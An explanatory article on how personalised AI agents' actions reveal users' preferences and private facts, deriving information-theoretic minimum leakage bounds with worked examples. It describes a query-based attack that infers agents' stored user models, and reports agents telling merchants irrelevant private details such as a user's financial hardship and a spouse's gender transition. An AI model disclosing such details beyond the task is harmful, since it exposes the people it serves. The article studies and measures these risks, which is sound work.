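# The trade-off between personalised agent behaviour and the privacy of user preferences

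## What it means for an agent to reveal preferences by acting

A personalised AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that stores information about a person and uses it when acting for them. It may search the web, buy goods, book a trip or write to someone. By design, two people who type the same request can get different results, because the agent has stored different information about each of them. But shops, websites and correspondents see some of what the agent does, and can use this to work out something about the person.

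Agents of this kind are now common. ChatGPT has had a memory feature since 2024, and Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot have all added one since, according to Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*. In June 2026 OpenAI began replacing its older system with one that goes through past conversations in the background and keeps an up-to-date summary of the user. ChatGPT's memory applies to hundreds of millions of people, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Dreaming*. Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion* reported that the company counted about 1.2 billion weekly users by the end of September, though users can switch memory off. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them daily.

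The assistants also use more personal data and do more than they did. Kumari writes in *AI memory explained* that Apple, Google, OpenAI and Meta are introducing features that draw on a user's emails, messages, photos and calendar. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *늘 하던대로 할까요?* reports that in May 2026 Google presented Gemini Spark, an agent meant to carry out tasks for its user around the clock.

An agent is aligned with a person to the extent that it acts on what that person wants, or would endorse after thinking it over. People want different things, so an agent that serves each of them well must behave differently for different people. Whether it can serve them well without revealing their preferences to observers is largely a question about information, and parts of that question have exact answers.

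### From preference to inference

Suppose a user asks an assistant to order dinner and says nothing about the food. From earlier conversations, the assistant has stored one of four preferences: vegetarian, halal, gluten-free or low-salt. The restaurant has never dealt with this user and considers the four equally likely. For simplicity, the menu has four dishes, each suiting exactly one preference. The assistant orders a dish, and the restaurant sees the order.

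The example has four stages:

preference (θ) → action (A) → view (V) → inference

The preference is what the user wants in the matter at hand. The action is what the agent does or says as a result, in this case the order. An observer is any party that sees part of the action, and its view is the part it sees. The inference is what the observer concludes from its view. Views of the same action can differ a good deal. The restaurant sees the dish, while the card payment company may see only a price.

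Users often mind revealing what a preference implies about them, rather than the preference itself. A person may not care who knows that they avoid gluten but care very much who knows that they have coeliac disease. A private fact (S) is something about the user that a given observer should not learn. The observer may infer it from the preference, as in this example, or learn it because the agent acts on it directly when it doesn't need to.

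Real agents act many times during one task. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) examines the source code of four agents, Codex, OpenHands, IterResearch and Open Deep Research. All four work in a loop. The agent reads what it has retrieved from the web, reasons about it together with the private context of its task, and chooses the next search or page to fetch. So private context can influence each choice, and outsiders can see the choices.

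The chain can also form a loop, without any attacker, when the user is the one reading. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes a pattern in which a user mentions changing shifts at work, the agent takes this for granted in a later session, and the user confirms it and adds a new detail, which also goes into memory.

### What the agent stores and what its behaviour shows

Most discussion of privacy in AI memory is about who can read the stored data, whether the provider encrypts it, and whether the user can delete it. These are real concerns. Kosmo notes that switching off ChatGPT's memory does not delete past chats, and that the system can draw on them again if the user switches memory back on. Kumari quotes software executive Sriram Subramanya as saying that users can rarely verify whether a deletion has reached every layer of a system.

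Even perfect protection of the stored preferences would not change the dinner order. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the record, but the agent has to decrypt a preference to use it, and the dish it orders then reveals that preference. Complete deletion stops the agent from revealing the preference in future orders, but also leaves it unable to choose the right dish. Deletion also doesn't remove the orders that the restaurant already has on file.

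A third kind of protection is to transform the record. Many systems now give the agent a short profile or a learned numerical representation instead of the user's old messages. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, call whatever user-specific state guides the agent's decisions a user model, and they grant that compressing it has benefits. In one earlier test that they cite, reducing a history to key facts cut the exact extraction of planted strings by 64 to 76%, while the agent kept nearly all of what it needed for personalisation. But if the agent can still personalise, it still has the useful information, and that information still affects what it does.

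To test this, Li and colleagues built an attacker with no access to the records, the user's account or the system behind it. The attacker could only make ordinary requests, such as asking for a restaurant, and could not ask the agent what it remembered. When a reply specified something the request had left open, such as vegetarian places when nobody had mentioned diet, the attacker treated it as a clue and chose further requests to check it. Li and colleagues scored the recovered claims against the true ones from 0 to 1, penalising both missed and false claims. Their method scored 0.62, while the best of seven existing attacks scored 0.10. On memory services run by Google, Amazon and the company Mem0, with at most three requests per user, it averaged 0.50, compared with 0.18.

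The users in these service tests were synthetic, and the attacker was looking for facts that the services had demonstrably retained. The attacker's ability to choose its questions also matters. In the main experiments, where it could ask up to 16 follow-ups, the text of the first reply alone gave a score of 0.003. A single action usually has many possible explanations, so the dinner order, which reveals everything at once, is an extreme case. Still, the attack never accessed the store, so securing the store would not have stopped it.

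### Measuring what an observer learns

Four quantities make "how much does the observer learn?" precise. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions that a good guesser would need, on average, to find out the value of some unknown X:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

With four equally likely preferences, the uncertainty about a user's preference is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are always enough to identify it. If nine in ten users were vegetarian, the uncertainty would be far lower, and the restaurant would have less to learn.

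Mutual information is the drop in that uncertainty when someone learns a second quantity Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If the assistant always orders the matching dish, no uncertainty remains and the order carries 2 bits about the preference, whereas an order that is the same for everyone carries none. *Technical Privacy Metrics* (2015), a survey of privacy metrics, lists mutual information between the true data and the adversary's observations as a measure of what a privacy mechanism leaks. It also lists a conditional version for an adversary with prior knowledge, where leakage is only what the observations add to that knowledge. This matters in practice because a restaurant that has already sent this user ten gluten-free meals learns almost nothing from the eleventh.

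A basic theorem ties mutual information to the chain. Processing data, however cleverly, cannot increase the information that they carry about their source. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives this as the data processing inequality, and for the dinner order it reads

I(θ;V) ≤ I(θ;A)

Suppose that two of the dishes cost 12 euros and two cost 18. The card company sees only the price, so it gets 1 bit, while the restaurant gets 2. The same inequality applies one step later, so an inference cannot contain more information about the preference than the view it was drawn from. A better model can get closer to that limit but cannot exceed it. *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023) states the condition for any such chain, which is that the first and last terms must be independent once the middle term is known. If the card company also holds the user's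 pharmacy receipts, its view includes both the receipts and the price, and the calculation has to include both.

Mutual information can mislead because it is an average. For an illness that affects one person in a hundred, a user's status has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. An agent that always revealed that status would therefore leak only 0.08 bits by this measure, even though the disclosure is complete.

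The other two measures do not depend on how common the fact is. Total variation distance compares two probability distributions, for example the orders that a restaurant would see from a vegetarian's assistant and from a halal eater's. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to the same event E:

TV(P,Q) = max over E of |P(E) − Q(E)|

Distinguishing advantage turns that gap into a guessing game. He, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Indistinguishable Agents*, set it up as follows. Fix the task. Toss a fair coin to choose which of two private facts is true of the user, and let the agent do its work. Then give the observer its view, along with the two candidates, and ask which one was true. The advantage is how far the observer does better than chance:

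Adv = |2 · Pr(correct guess) − 1|

An observer's advantage runs from 0, for pure guessing, to 1, for certainty, though some papers write it as 0 to 100. The best possible observer guesses correctly with probability ½(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation, so no observer's advantage can exceed TV. When He and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, shop for simulated users, an observer with the merchant's view reached an advantage of 0.56, which means it correctly guessed facts that the purchase did not require 78 times in 100.

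The game works equally well for preferences. The table below applies it to three versions of the dinner assistant. The middle version remembers imperfectly, so it orders the right dish 70% of the time and each wrong dish 10% of the time.

| Assistant | User gets the right dish | Information in the order, I(θ;A) | Restaurant's best guess among four is right | Advantage between any two preferences (average for the first row: 0) |
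|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dish for everyone | 25% | 0 bits | 25% | 0 |
| Patchy memory | 70% | 0.64 bits | 70% | 0.6 |
| Always the right dish | 100% | 2 bits | 100% | 1 |

In all three rows, the restaurant guesses the user's preference correctly exactly as often as the user gets a dish that suits it. This follows from the setup of the example, in which each dish suits only one preference and the restaurant sees the dish, and not from the definitions alone.

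### An old claim about a trade-off

The idea that personalisation and loss of privacy must rise together is older than language models. Websites that recommended books and tailored search results needed data about their visitors, and less data generally meant worse recommendations. Around the turn of the century, this led people to talk of a "trade-off" between privacy and personalisation, as if each gain in one meant about an equal loss of the other.

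In *Privacy-Enhanced Personalization* (2007), the computer scientist Alfred Kobsa questioned this simple picture on two grounds. One was that people's acceptance of a personalised system depends not only on the amount of data but also on what kind of information the site wants, whether they trust the site, and whether they know what it will do with the data. In one experiment, visitors disclosed significantly more when the site explained, item by item, what they would gain and how it would handle the answer. This is good evidence about people's willingness to share, but not about how much a given disclosure reveals.

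Kobsa also argued that some methods of personalisation gave far more privacy than the usual ones at nearly the same quality. A site could know its users only by pseudonym, or the computation could run on the user's own machine. Users could also alter some of their ratings before submitting them, so that they could plausibly deny any one of them. Kobsa did not think these methods made a complete technical solution, and most were still research projects, but they showed that gaining privacy did not have to mean losing an equal amount of personalisation.

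Those methods mostly guard against the site that does the personalising. An agent that acts in the world also reveals preferences to parties who never held the user's data. Even if the dinner assistant ran and stored its data only on the user's phone, the restaurant would still learn the preference from the order. A pseudonym would help more, unless the delivery address identified the user.

Whether the trade-off is inherent in a given case depends on three questions. One is who observes the agent's actions. A restaurant has to see which dish the agent orders, because it has to cook it, but the card company may not need to see anything that varies with the dish.

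An action must reveal some minimum of information to suit the user, and anything beyond that is avoidable. A kitchen, for example, must know to leave out gluten but does not need to know why. Current assistants do not always limit themselves to the information a task needs. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer, had told a chatbot about his divorce, and it brought up the divorce when he asked for help with his schedule, Hindustan Times reported.

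The last question is how much adaptation is worth having. Del Rosario had also mentioned that he was trying to lose weight, and the chatbot took this into account when recommending restaurants for a trip. He had not planned to stick to the diet there. If an agent had booked a table on that basis, the restaurant might have learnt about the diet, and he would have had a worse holiday.

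## The least information that useful personalisation must carry

In the dinner example, the accuracy of the restaurant's guesses was tied exactly to the user's benefit, because the menu had one dish for each preference. Most tasks are more complicated, since one action may suit several kinds of user and some preferences are far more common than others. Even then, if an agent serves people better by adapting to them than it could by treating everyone alike, its actions must carry some information about what they want. A short proof gives the minimum amount.

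The idea behind the proof is that anyone who saw everything the assistant ordered could copy those orders and serve each user equally well, without meeting the user or opening the assistant's memory. So the orders themselves must contain enough information about each user to account for the improvement from personalisation.

### The argument in full

Score the benefit of every action from 0 to 1, and write u(θ,a) for the benefit of action a to a user with preference θ. For dinner, the score is 1 if the dish suits the user and 0 if it doesn't. The best generic policy picks whichever single action does best on average across all users. With four equally common preferences any dish will do, and the average benefit is 0.25. The personalisation gain G is what the agent achieves beyond that:

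G = E[u(θ,A)] − max over a of E[u(θ,a)]

Here E means the average over users.

If we shuffle the orders that the assistant placed for a large number of users and hand them out again at random, each dish turns up as often as before and the users are the same, but the orders no longer depend on who receives them. We call the real joint distribution of preferences and orders P, and the shuffled one Q.

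The shuffled orders cannot beat the best generic policy. Under Q, every user gets a dish that somebody drew without regard to preference. The expected benefit is therefore an average of what the individual dishes achieve across the whole population, and an average cannot exceed the best of its parts. So the gain is no larger than the difference between the real orders and the shuffled ones:

G ≤ E_P[u] − E_Q[u]

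That difference has a ceiling too. Benefits lie between 0 and 1, so moving some amount of probability from one set of outcomes to another changes the average benefit by at most that amount. The total amount that has to move to turn Q into P is the total variation distance, which gives

G ≤ TV(P,Q)

*On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off* (Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2022) uses this distance as a measure of leakage in its own right and points out that it determines how well a guesser can tell real pairs from shuffled ones. The guesser sees a single user's preference and order, after a fair coin has decided whether the pair is real or shuffled. For the assistant that always orders the right dish, TV is 0.75, so the best possible guess is right with probability ½(1 + 0.75), or 87.5%.

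The last step uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that bounds total variation by another measure of how far apart two distributions are, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When one distribution is the real pairing and the other is the shuffled pairing, that divergence is exactly the mutual information. The inequality then reads TV(P,Q) ≤ √(I(θ;A)/2), with information in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Putting the steps together:

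I(θ;A) ≥ 2G² nats, or about 2.89G² bits

The perfect assistant has a gain of 0.75, so its orders must carry at least 1.62 bits about the preference.

These steps are not new, and researchers in other fields have used them for different purposes. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, compare a real pairing with an independent one to show that a learning algorithm cannot overfit much if its output depends only slightly on its training data. Their version also covers quantities with no upper limit, as long as extreme values are rare enough. In evolutionary biology, *Predicting the ancestral character changes in a tree* (2013) shows that the chance of correctly guessing an ancestor's trait from those of its descendants is at most the share of the most common trait plus √(I/2). The dinner bound is the same inequality, with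 preferences in place of the ancestor's traits and orders in place of the descendants' traits.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves the closest related result in decision theory. An observation can improve a decision by at most L√(I/2), where L is the largest possible loss and I is the information that the observation carries about whatever the decision depends on. If the observation is the agent's own action, one possible decision is to copy it, so the copying argument becomes a proof with the same bound.

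### What the proof assumes

The proof holds regardless of how the agent works, so a larger model or an encrypted memory doesn't change the bound. However, the proof depends on how one sets up the comparison.

The distribution of preferences must reflect what the observer already knows, and the generic policy may use the same knowledge. If a restaurant already knows that this user is vegetarian, G is 0 and the order need not reveal anything new. The preference θ must also include everything about the user that the agent adapts to. If the assistant adapts to both diet and budget, the bound applies to the two together, and the information revealed might be almost all about budget.

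The gain must also be positive for the bound to give a minimum. Actual agents can do worse than a generic policy, although the best personalised policy cannot, because an agent can always ignore what it knows about its user and act generically. The chatbot that applied Brian Del Rosario's diet to his holiday restaurants may have done worse than one with no memory. The bound gives no minimum for such an agent, which may still leak a great deal.

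### The exact minimum

The bound 2G² is simple because it ignores almost everything about the task. The exact minimum comes from rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon created to study compression. Its central question is how few bits a sender can use to describe something if the receiver will tolerate a certain level of error. The answer is the rate-distortion function:

R(D) = the smallest I(θ;A) among all policies whose average loss is at most D

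For an agent, the loss is the benefit that the user misses out on. *Rate-Accuracy Bounds in Visual Coding for Machines* (2025) states the guarantee for compression that no scheme can use a rate below the rate-distortion function and keep its errors within D. The same function also gives a minimum for leakage. *Utility and Privacy of Data Sources* (2010) argues that, for databases, a publisher who picks the minimum rate for a given level of usefulness also reveals the least about the source.

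An agent can reach the minimum in a single action by choosing at random with the right probabilities, whereas a compressor generally gets close to it only by encoding long blocks of data together.

The dinner example has an exact formula. Suppose there are K equally likely preferences, each with its own dish, and the assistant orders the right one with probability p. Someone who sees the order can resolve the remaining uncertainty in two stages. They find out whether the dish was right, which takes H(p) bits on average, where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability p of yes. If it was wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, they find out which of the other K − 1 preferences is the true one, and that takes at most log₂(K−1) bits. The uncertainty left after seeing the order cannot exceed this total, so

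I(θ;A) ≥ log₂K − H(p) − (1−p)log₂(K−1)

This is Fano's inequality, and it holds for any p of at least 1/K. Below that level the minimum is 0, since an assistant that knows nothing can do as well. *InfoPO* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask users better questions, derives the same expression for an agent that must work out which of M equally likely goals its user has. Its purpose is the opposite of protecting privacy. Success requires at least this much information to reach the agent's actions, so the method rewards the agent when the user's answers change what it does next.

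For four preferences, the two bounds compare as follows.

| User gets the right dish | Gain, G | Simple bound, 2G² (in bits) | Exact minimum (in bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 1.22 | 1.37 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 1.62 | 2 |

The simple bound is close to the exact values in this example. Here G equals the total variation distance, so the bound's entire shortfall comes from Pinsker's inequality. The exact column also shows that each further gain in accuracy requires more information as accuracy rises. Going from 25% to 50% takes 0.21 bits, while going from 90% to 100% takes 0.63.

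The assistant with the patchy memory, which spread its mistakes evenly over the wrong dishes, leaked the minimum for its 70% success rate. Another assistant might also be right 70% of the time but always make the same mistake for each preference, say by sending vegetarians the halal dish, halal eaters the gluten-free one, and so on round the menu. Each order now rules out two of the four preferences, and the leakage is 1.12 bits. That is 0.48 bits more than the first assistant leaked, with no improvement in accuracy.

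### When most people want the same thing

The simple bound can be far too low when one preference dominates. Suppose that one user in ten dislikes coriander, and the assistant must choose between a dish with it and a dish without. Ordering coriander for everyone is right 90% of the time and reveals nothing. For a choice between two options, *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026) gives the exact minimum as H(q) − H(D), where q is the minority's share and D is the error rate. Getting every order right takes H(0.1) = 0.47 bits. This raises accuracy by only 0.1 over ordering coriander for everyone, and the simple bound for that gain is 0.03 bits, about a sixteenth of the true minimum.

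The two examples differ even more for small gains. In the four-dish example, where no generic choice stands out, raising the success rate one percentage point above the generic level requires about 0.0004 bits. In the coriander example, the same gain requires about 0.03 bits, some eighty times as much. A little personalisation needs very little information when the population is evenly divided, but much more when the agent has to single out a minority.

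The minimum-leakage policy also works badly for that minority. An assistant that must be right 95% of the time overall has to leak at least 0.18 bits. The policy that achieves this minimum gets the order right for 99.7% of the people who are happy with coriander, but for only 53% of those who dislike it. *Utility-Privacy Tradeoff in Databases* (Sankar, Rajagopalan and Poor, 2011) describes the same effect in published data, where the best scheme suppresses or heavily distorts rare values and barely changes common ones. The paper presents this as a strength, because rare records reveal the most about the people in them. For a personal agent it is a serious drawback, because people with unusual preferences are the ones the generic policy already fails.

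If the assistant must be right 95% of the time for each group separately, the minimum rises to 0.30 bits. The least possible leakage therefore depends on whether the accuracy requirement applies to the average or to each group. *Information-Theoretic Privacy with General Distortion Constraints* (2017) derives the minimum for a related requirement, which limits how often the result may fall short by more than a given amount.

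### Memory has a minimum too

An agent can act only on what it has stored or can look up. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) models this as a chain from the user's state to the agent's record of the user to the action. The data processing inequality implies that the action cannot carry more information about the user than the record does. To produce a given benefit, the action must carry some minimum amount of information about the user, so the record must carry at least that much.

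*Harness Evolution as Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound on the errors an agent makes when its memory is too small. Suppose a user has d independent yes-or-no preferences, with both answers equally likely, and the memory can hold only B bits. Then the average share p of preferences that the agent gets wrong must satisfy H(p) ≥ 1 − B/d, where H is the binary entropy function. With 100 preferences and 50 bits of memory, the agent will get at least 11% of them wrong on average. People's preferences tend to be correlated, so a real memory of the same size could lead to fewer errors. Even so, past a certain point, reducing an agent's memory to protect its user's privacy makes the agent act wrongly more often.

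### A lot of information can bring little benefit

The bound shows that a large gain requires information. An action can still carry a lot of information and bring hardly any gain. Tuisov gives a construction that can be applied to the dinner order. Suppose half of all users want cutlery with their meal, one in ten dislikes coriander, and a mistake about cutlery matters a hundredth as much as a mistake about coriander. An order that gets the cutlery right carries 1 bit of information about the user and raises the benefit by 0.005. An order that gets the coriander right carries 0.47 bits and raises the benefit by 0.099. The cutlery choice therefore reveals about twice as much for about a twentieth of the gain, and Tuisov proves that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large.

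*InfoPO* contains some experimental evidence of this. One version of the method rewarded the agent only for letting users' and environments' responses influence its next action, and not for completing the task. With the small model Qwen3-4B, that version averaged 0.319 over thirteen benchmark scores, slightly below the untrained model's 0.326, while the full method reached 0.481. With Qwen2.5-7B, that version raised the average from 0.267 to 0.312, but the full method reached 0.455. These experiments measured task performance, not privacy, but they suggest that making an agent's behaviour depend more on its user is a poor way to make it more useful, unless something also checks whether the dependence helps.

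The minimum is a poor guide to how much private information a particular agent leaks. An agent with a gain of 0.1 might leak 0.03 bits or 10. Finding out how much of the leakage is avoidable requires measuring what the agent actually leaks and comparing it with the minimum for that gain.

### What the bound doesn't show

The result proves only that some information about the preference passes into the action. This is much weaker than proving that useful agents must violate privacy.

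The mathematics is the same for sensitive and trivial preferences. If half of all customers take milk in their coffee, an assistant that always gets it right reveals 1 bit. An assistant also reveals 1 bit if its choice of clinic shows which of two equally common conditions its user has. A harmless preference can also be correlated with a sensitive fact, but the strength of that correlation cannot be determined from the gain.

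The information also need not identify anyone. Picking one person out of a million takes about 20 bits. A dinner order that reveals one of four equally common preferences carries 2 bits, which leaves 250,000 candidates if the restaurant has no other information, such as a delivery address.

Finally, the minimum applies to the action as a whole, and a particular observer may see very little of that action. The data processing inequality limits how much an observer's view can reveal about the user's preferences, but it does not guarantee that the view reveals anything. If all four dishes cost 12 euros, the card company learns nothing from the price, however well the order suits the user. Some retrieval systems even hide the agent's choice from the party supplying the record.

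The exception is a party that has to do the adapting itself. The kitchen can base its cooking only on what it receives. If the whole benefit comes from the dish it sends out, the same proof applies with the kitchen's view in place of the action, and the kitchen has to learn at least 2G² nats. This can be avoided if someone else makes the final choice. For example, the assistant could order all four dishes every time and let the user eat the right one. The kitchen would then learn nothing about the preference, but three meals would be wasted each time.

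### When the minimum is zero

If the best generic policy already does as well as a personalised one, G is 0 and the agent can match that benefit without revealing anything. The obvious case is a population in which everyone wants the same thing. It is also enough for everyone to lean the same way, as a formula from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, makes clear. They consider an agent choosing between two plans, such as a museum tour of Tokyo and an anime-themed one. Let z be the probability that a given user prefers the museums. The gain from choosing separately for each user is

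G = E|z − ½| − |E[z] − ½|

Suppose half of the users prefer the museums with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.6. The museum tour is the better choice for both groups, so the formula gives a gain of 0. If the second group's probability is 0.1 instead, the gain is 0.4. Zhang and colleagues conclude that personalisation becomes more necessary as preferences become more diverse, but their formula supports only the narrower conclusion that diversity matters when it changes which plan is best.

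The minimum is also zero when people want different things but one action suits them all. If the menu includes a lentil stew that is vegetarian, halal, gluten-free and low in salt, the assistant can order it for everyone, with a benefit of 1 and no leakage. If instead one dish suits both vegetarians and halal eaters, and another suits the other two groups, satisfying everyone takes 1 bit instead of 2. Treating users in groups takes advantage of this overlap. The minimum depends on how far the sets of acceptable actions overlap, rather than on how many different preferences there are, so a restaurant could reduce what its customers' assistants reveal by changing its menu.

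An agent can leak information even when the minimum is zero. If the stew is on the menu but the assistant still orders each user's matching dish, it reveals 2 bits without improving the scores used here. If a user is tired of lentils and would prefer a change, the scores should include variety, and the minimum will no longer be zero.

Some preferences never affect what the agent does, so its actions do not reveal them. If an assistant is as likely to order a given dinner for an opera lover as for an opera hater, then by Bayes' rule, seeing the order does not change the odds that its user loves opera. This holds however much the agent has stored about the user's taste in opera, though anyone who broke into its memory could still read that information.

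However, "never affects" is a strict condition that covers the timing and wording of the order as well as the dish. A preference that has no effect on dinner may also greatly affect a weekend trip. Diet and taste in music might be correlated, in which case the dish would reveal something about the user's taste in opera by revealing their diet.

An ordinary order can also reveal a preference. If an assistant leaves out coriander for everyone who dislikes it, an ordinary order raises the restaurant's confidence that the user doesn't mind coriander from 90% to 100%. To keep the dislike private, the assistant would have to order the same way for users who dislike coriander and users who don't, even though it could have served some of them better.

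## Separating the preference a task needs from the fact behind it

The minimum of 2G² nats applies to the preference, but users often care more about the private fact behind it. *Privacy-Utility Trade-Offs Against Limited Adversaries* (2021) gives the example of taste in media, which helps a recommendation service but also correlates with political affiliation. Similarly, asking for cheap goods can suggest money trouble, and asking for a step-free room can suggest a disability. How much an observer learns about the private fact depends on how strongly the fact correlates with the preference and on whether the agent discloses more than the task needs.

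### Necessary and avoidable leakage

Suppose an assistant books hotel rooms for 100 guests. Ten have diabetes and need a fridge for their insulin. Another 20 need a fridge for other reasons, such as baby milk, and the other 70 don't need one. The private fact S is whether a guest has diabetes. The task-necessary context C is the information the action must reflect for the task to succeed, here whether the guest needs a fridge. The hotel's view V is whatever the assistant sends it.

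The hotel knows these proportions but nothing about any particular guest, so its uncertainty about whether a guest has diabetes starts at H(0.1) = 0.47 bits. If the assistant requests a fridge without giving a reason, a guest who requests one has a one-third chance of having diabetes, and a guest who doesn't request one certainly doesn't have it. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.3 × 0.92 = 0.28 bits, so the request reveals 0.19 bits. If the assistant asks for "a fridge for insulin" whenever that is the reason, the hotel learns all 0.47 bits. It needed to know about the fridge but not the insulin, so 0.28 of those bits were avoidable.

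He and colleagues prove the general rule behind this calculation:

I(S;V) = I(S;C) + I(S;V|C)

For any three quantities, the information that the view V and the context C together give about S is the information C gives alone plus what V adds once C is known: I(S;V,C) = I(S;C) + I(S;V|C). If the task can succeed only when the observer can read the context off the view, the view already contains the context, so I(S;V,C) = I(S;V).

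Any agent that completes the task leaks at least I(S;C), the necessary leakage. The avoidable leakage, I(S;V|C), is what someone who already knows what the task needs can still learn about the underlying fact from the view. It is zero exactly when guests with the same need look the same to the hotel, whether or not they have diabetes.

One of the simulated users in He and colleagues' shopping tests had lost a pension and wanted cheap gardening gloves. The agent told the store's assistant that the customer was retired and had financial difficulties, when "cheap" would have been enough. Another user wanted wipes for a CPAP mask, which people wear to treat sleep apnoea. Buying these wipes unavoidably suggests to the store that the customer has sleep apnoea. But the agent also mentioned financial difficulties and "a personal transition" (the user had written about a spouse's gender transition),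 neither of which helped to find the wipes.

In the harder of the two shopping settings, 10.2% of the irrelevant private details reached the merchant, along with 64.3% of the product requirements. Training the agent to act the same regardless of the private fact reduced the share of irrelevant details to 0.4% and the share of requirements to 51.8%. The private details in these tasks were chosen to be unrelated to the product, so almost all the leakage was avoidable. Tasks like the hotel booking, where the need itself suggests the illness, leave less room to reduce leakage.

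The floor has the same limits as the minimum for preferences. It applies only to an observer who must learn the context, and it disappears if one choice suits everyone, for example when every room has a fridge.

Leaving out the reason protects guests with diabetes only if the assistant leaves it out for everyone. If it writes "for baby milk" when that is the reason but gives no reason when the guest needs insulin, the hotel can be certain that a request without a reason comes from a guest with diabetes, and it again learns 0.47 bits. If the assistant omits every reason, the hotel can't tell guests with diabetes from the 20 guests with other reasons, so it also suspects each of those 20 of having diabetes, with probability one third.

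### Accepting a less accurate action

Where the floor itself is too high, the agent can reveal less only by completing the task less accurately. Information theorists have studied this choice as a design problem. Someone holds useful data Y, such as the need for a fridge, which correlates with a private fact S. They release some U that should convey as much as possible about Y while keeping the leakage about S below a limit ε:

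maximise I(Y;U) subject to I(S;U) ≤ ε

Much of this work builds on *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (Calmon and Fawaz, 2012). In its setting, a party uses the data it receives to provide a service but may also use it to infer the private fact, as the hotel may here. There is no outside eavesdropper. Calmon and Fawaz measure the threat by how much the release improves the receiver's guesses about S. If guesses are scored by logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, the average improvement is exactly I(S;U).

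They then look for the release that leaks least while keeping the average error, or distortion, within a set limit. This is a convex problem, so standard software can solve it efficiently. If the private fact fully determines the preference, as it would if all guests with diabetes needed fridges and nobody else did, there is nothing to separate. The problem then reduces to the rate-distortion problem that gives the minimum leakage for the preference itself.

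Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, measure usefulness, as well as leakage, by mutual information. Their privacy funnel is the smallest I(S;U) among all releases with I(Y;U) of at least R. They justify the leakage measure with a bound of the same form as Tuisov's. If a guess can gain or lose at most L, seeing the release improves the average result by at most 2√2·L·√I(S;U), with information in nats. This guarantee is weak unless the leakage is tiny, since it keeps the improvement below a tenth of L only when the release leaks less than about 0.002 bits.

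The funnel is also hard to compute. *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (2026) proves that no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP. Makhdoumi and colleagues offer a method that starts by releasing everything, then merges possible outputs two at a time. At each step it chooses the merger that removes the most leakage while keeping I(Y;U) at or above R. Choosing the best merger at each step does not guarantee the best final result.

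The hotel example shows how this can go wrong. If the useful data includes the reason, the possible outputs are "fridge for insulin", "fridge for something else" and "no fridge". With R at 0.8 bits, the method merges the two fridge requests into a plain "fridge", as a careful assistant would. With R at 0.7 bits, it merges "fridge for insulin" with "no fridge", which reduces the leakage to 0.03 bits but leaves all ten guests with diabetes without a fridge.

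Mutual information allows this because it doesn't measure whether a release is useful. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (2023) points out that an arbitrary one-to-one scrambling of the data keeps all of its information. For example, an assistant that requested a fridge for exactly the guests who didn't need one would get a perfect score. Calmon and Fawaz's version suits agents better because its distortion measure can penalise a missing insulin fridge far more than an unnecessary one.

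### Useful releases that leak nothing

The strictest version of the problem sets ε to zero, which makes the release statistically independent of the private fact. This condition is called perfect privacy. *Managing your Private and Public Data* (2014) states that inference then cannot do better than an uninformed guess. A release that reveals nothing meets the condition trivially, so *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) reserves the term "perfect privacy" for cases where the release still conveys something about the useful data.

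An assistant can reveal part of a preference without revealing anything about the private fact when different mixtures of preferences give the same probabilities for that fact. Suppose guests divide equally among three breakfasts, and the rates of diabetes among those who choose the first, second and third are 5%, 10% and 15%. The assistant could reveal only whether a guest wants the second breakfast. The rate is 10% among those who do and averages 10% among those who don't, so the hotel learns nothing about diabetes. It learns 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of information about the guest's breakfast choice, but if the guest doesn't want the second breakfast, the kitchen still can't tell which of the other two to cook.

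*On Perfect Privacy* (2017) shows that finding the most informative release of this kind is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. But sometimes no informative release of this kind exists. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) proves that if the preference and the private fact each have two possible values and are correlated, any release that is based only on the preference and conveys something about it also leaks something about the fact. In the fridge example, a third of the guests who need a fridge have diabetes and none of the others do, so any signal that is more common in one group shifts the hotel's estimate of whether a guest has diabetes. *On Perfect Privacy* finds the same for two correlated quantities that jointly follow a bell curve.

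### When the agent also knows the private fact

An agent that knows the private fact has more options. Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access*, compare a releaser that sees only the useful data with one that sees the private fact too. They write g for the most that the first can convey about Y at leakage ε, and h for the most that the second can. An agent can always ignore what it knows about S, so g cannot exceed h. Both have the same ceiling:

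g ≤ h ≤ H(Y|S) + ε

A release can convey at most H(Y|S), the part of the preference that the private fact doesn't explain, plus whatever leakage the limit permits. Zamani and colleagues prove that g and h both reach this maximum if the useful data already determine the private fact, since direct access to that fact then adds nothing.

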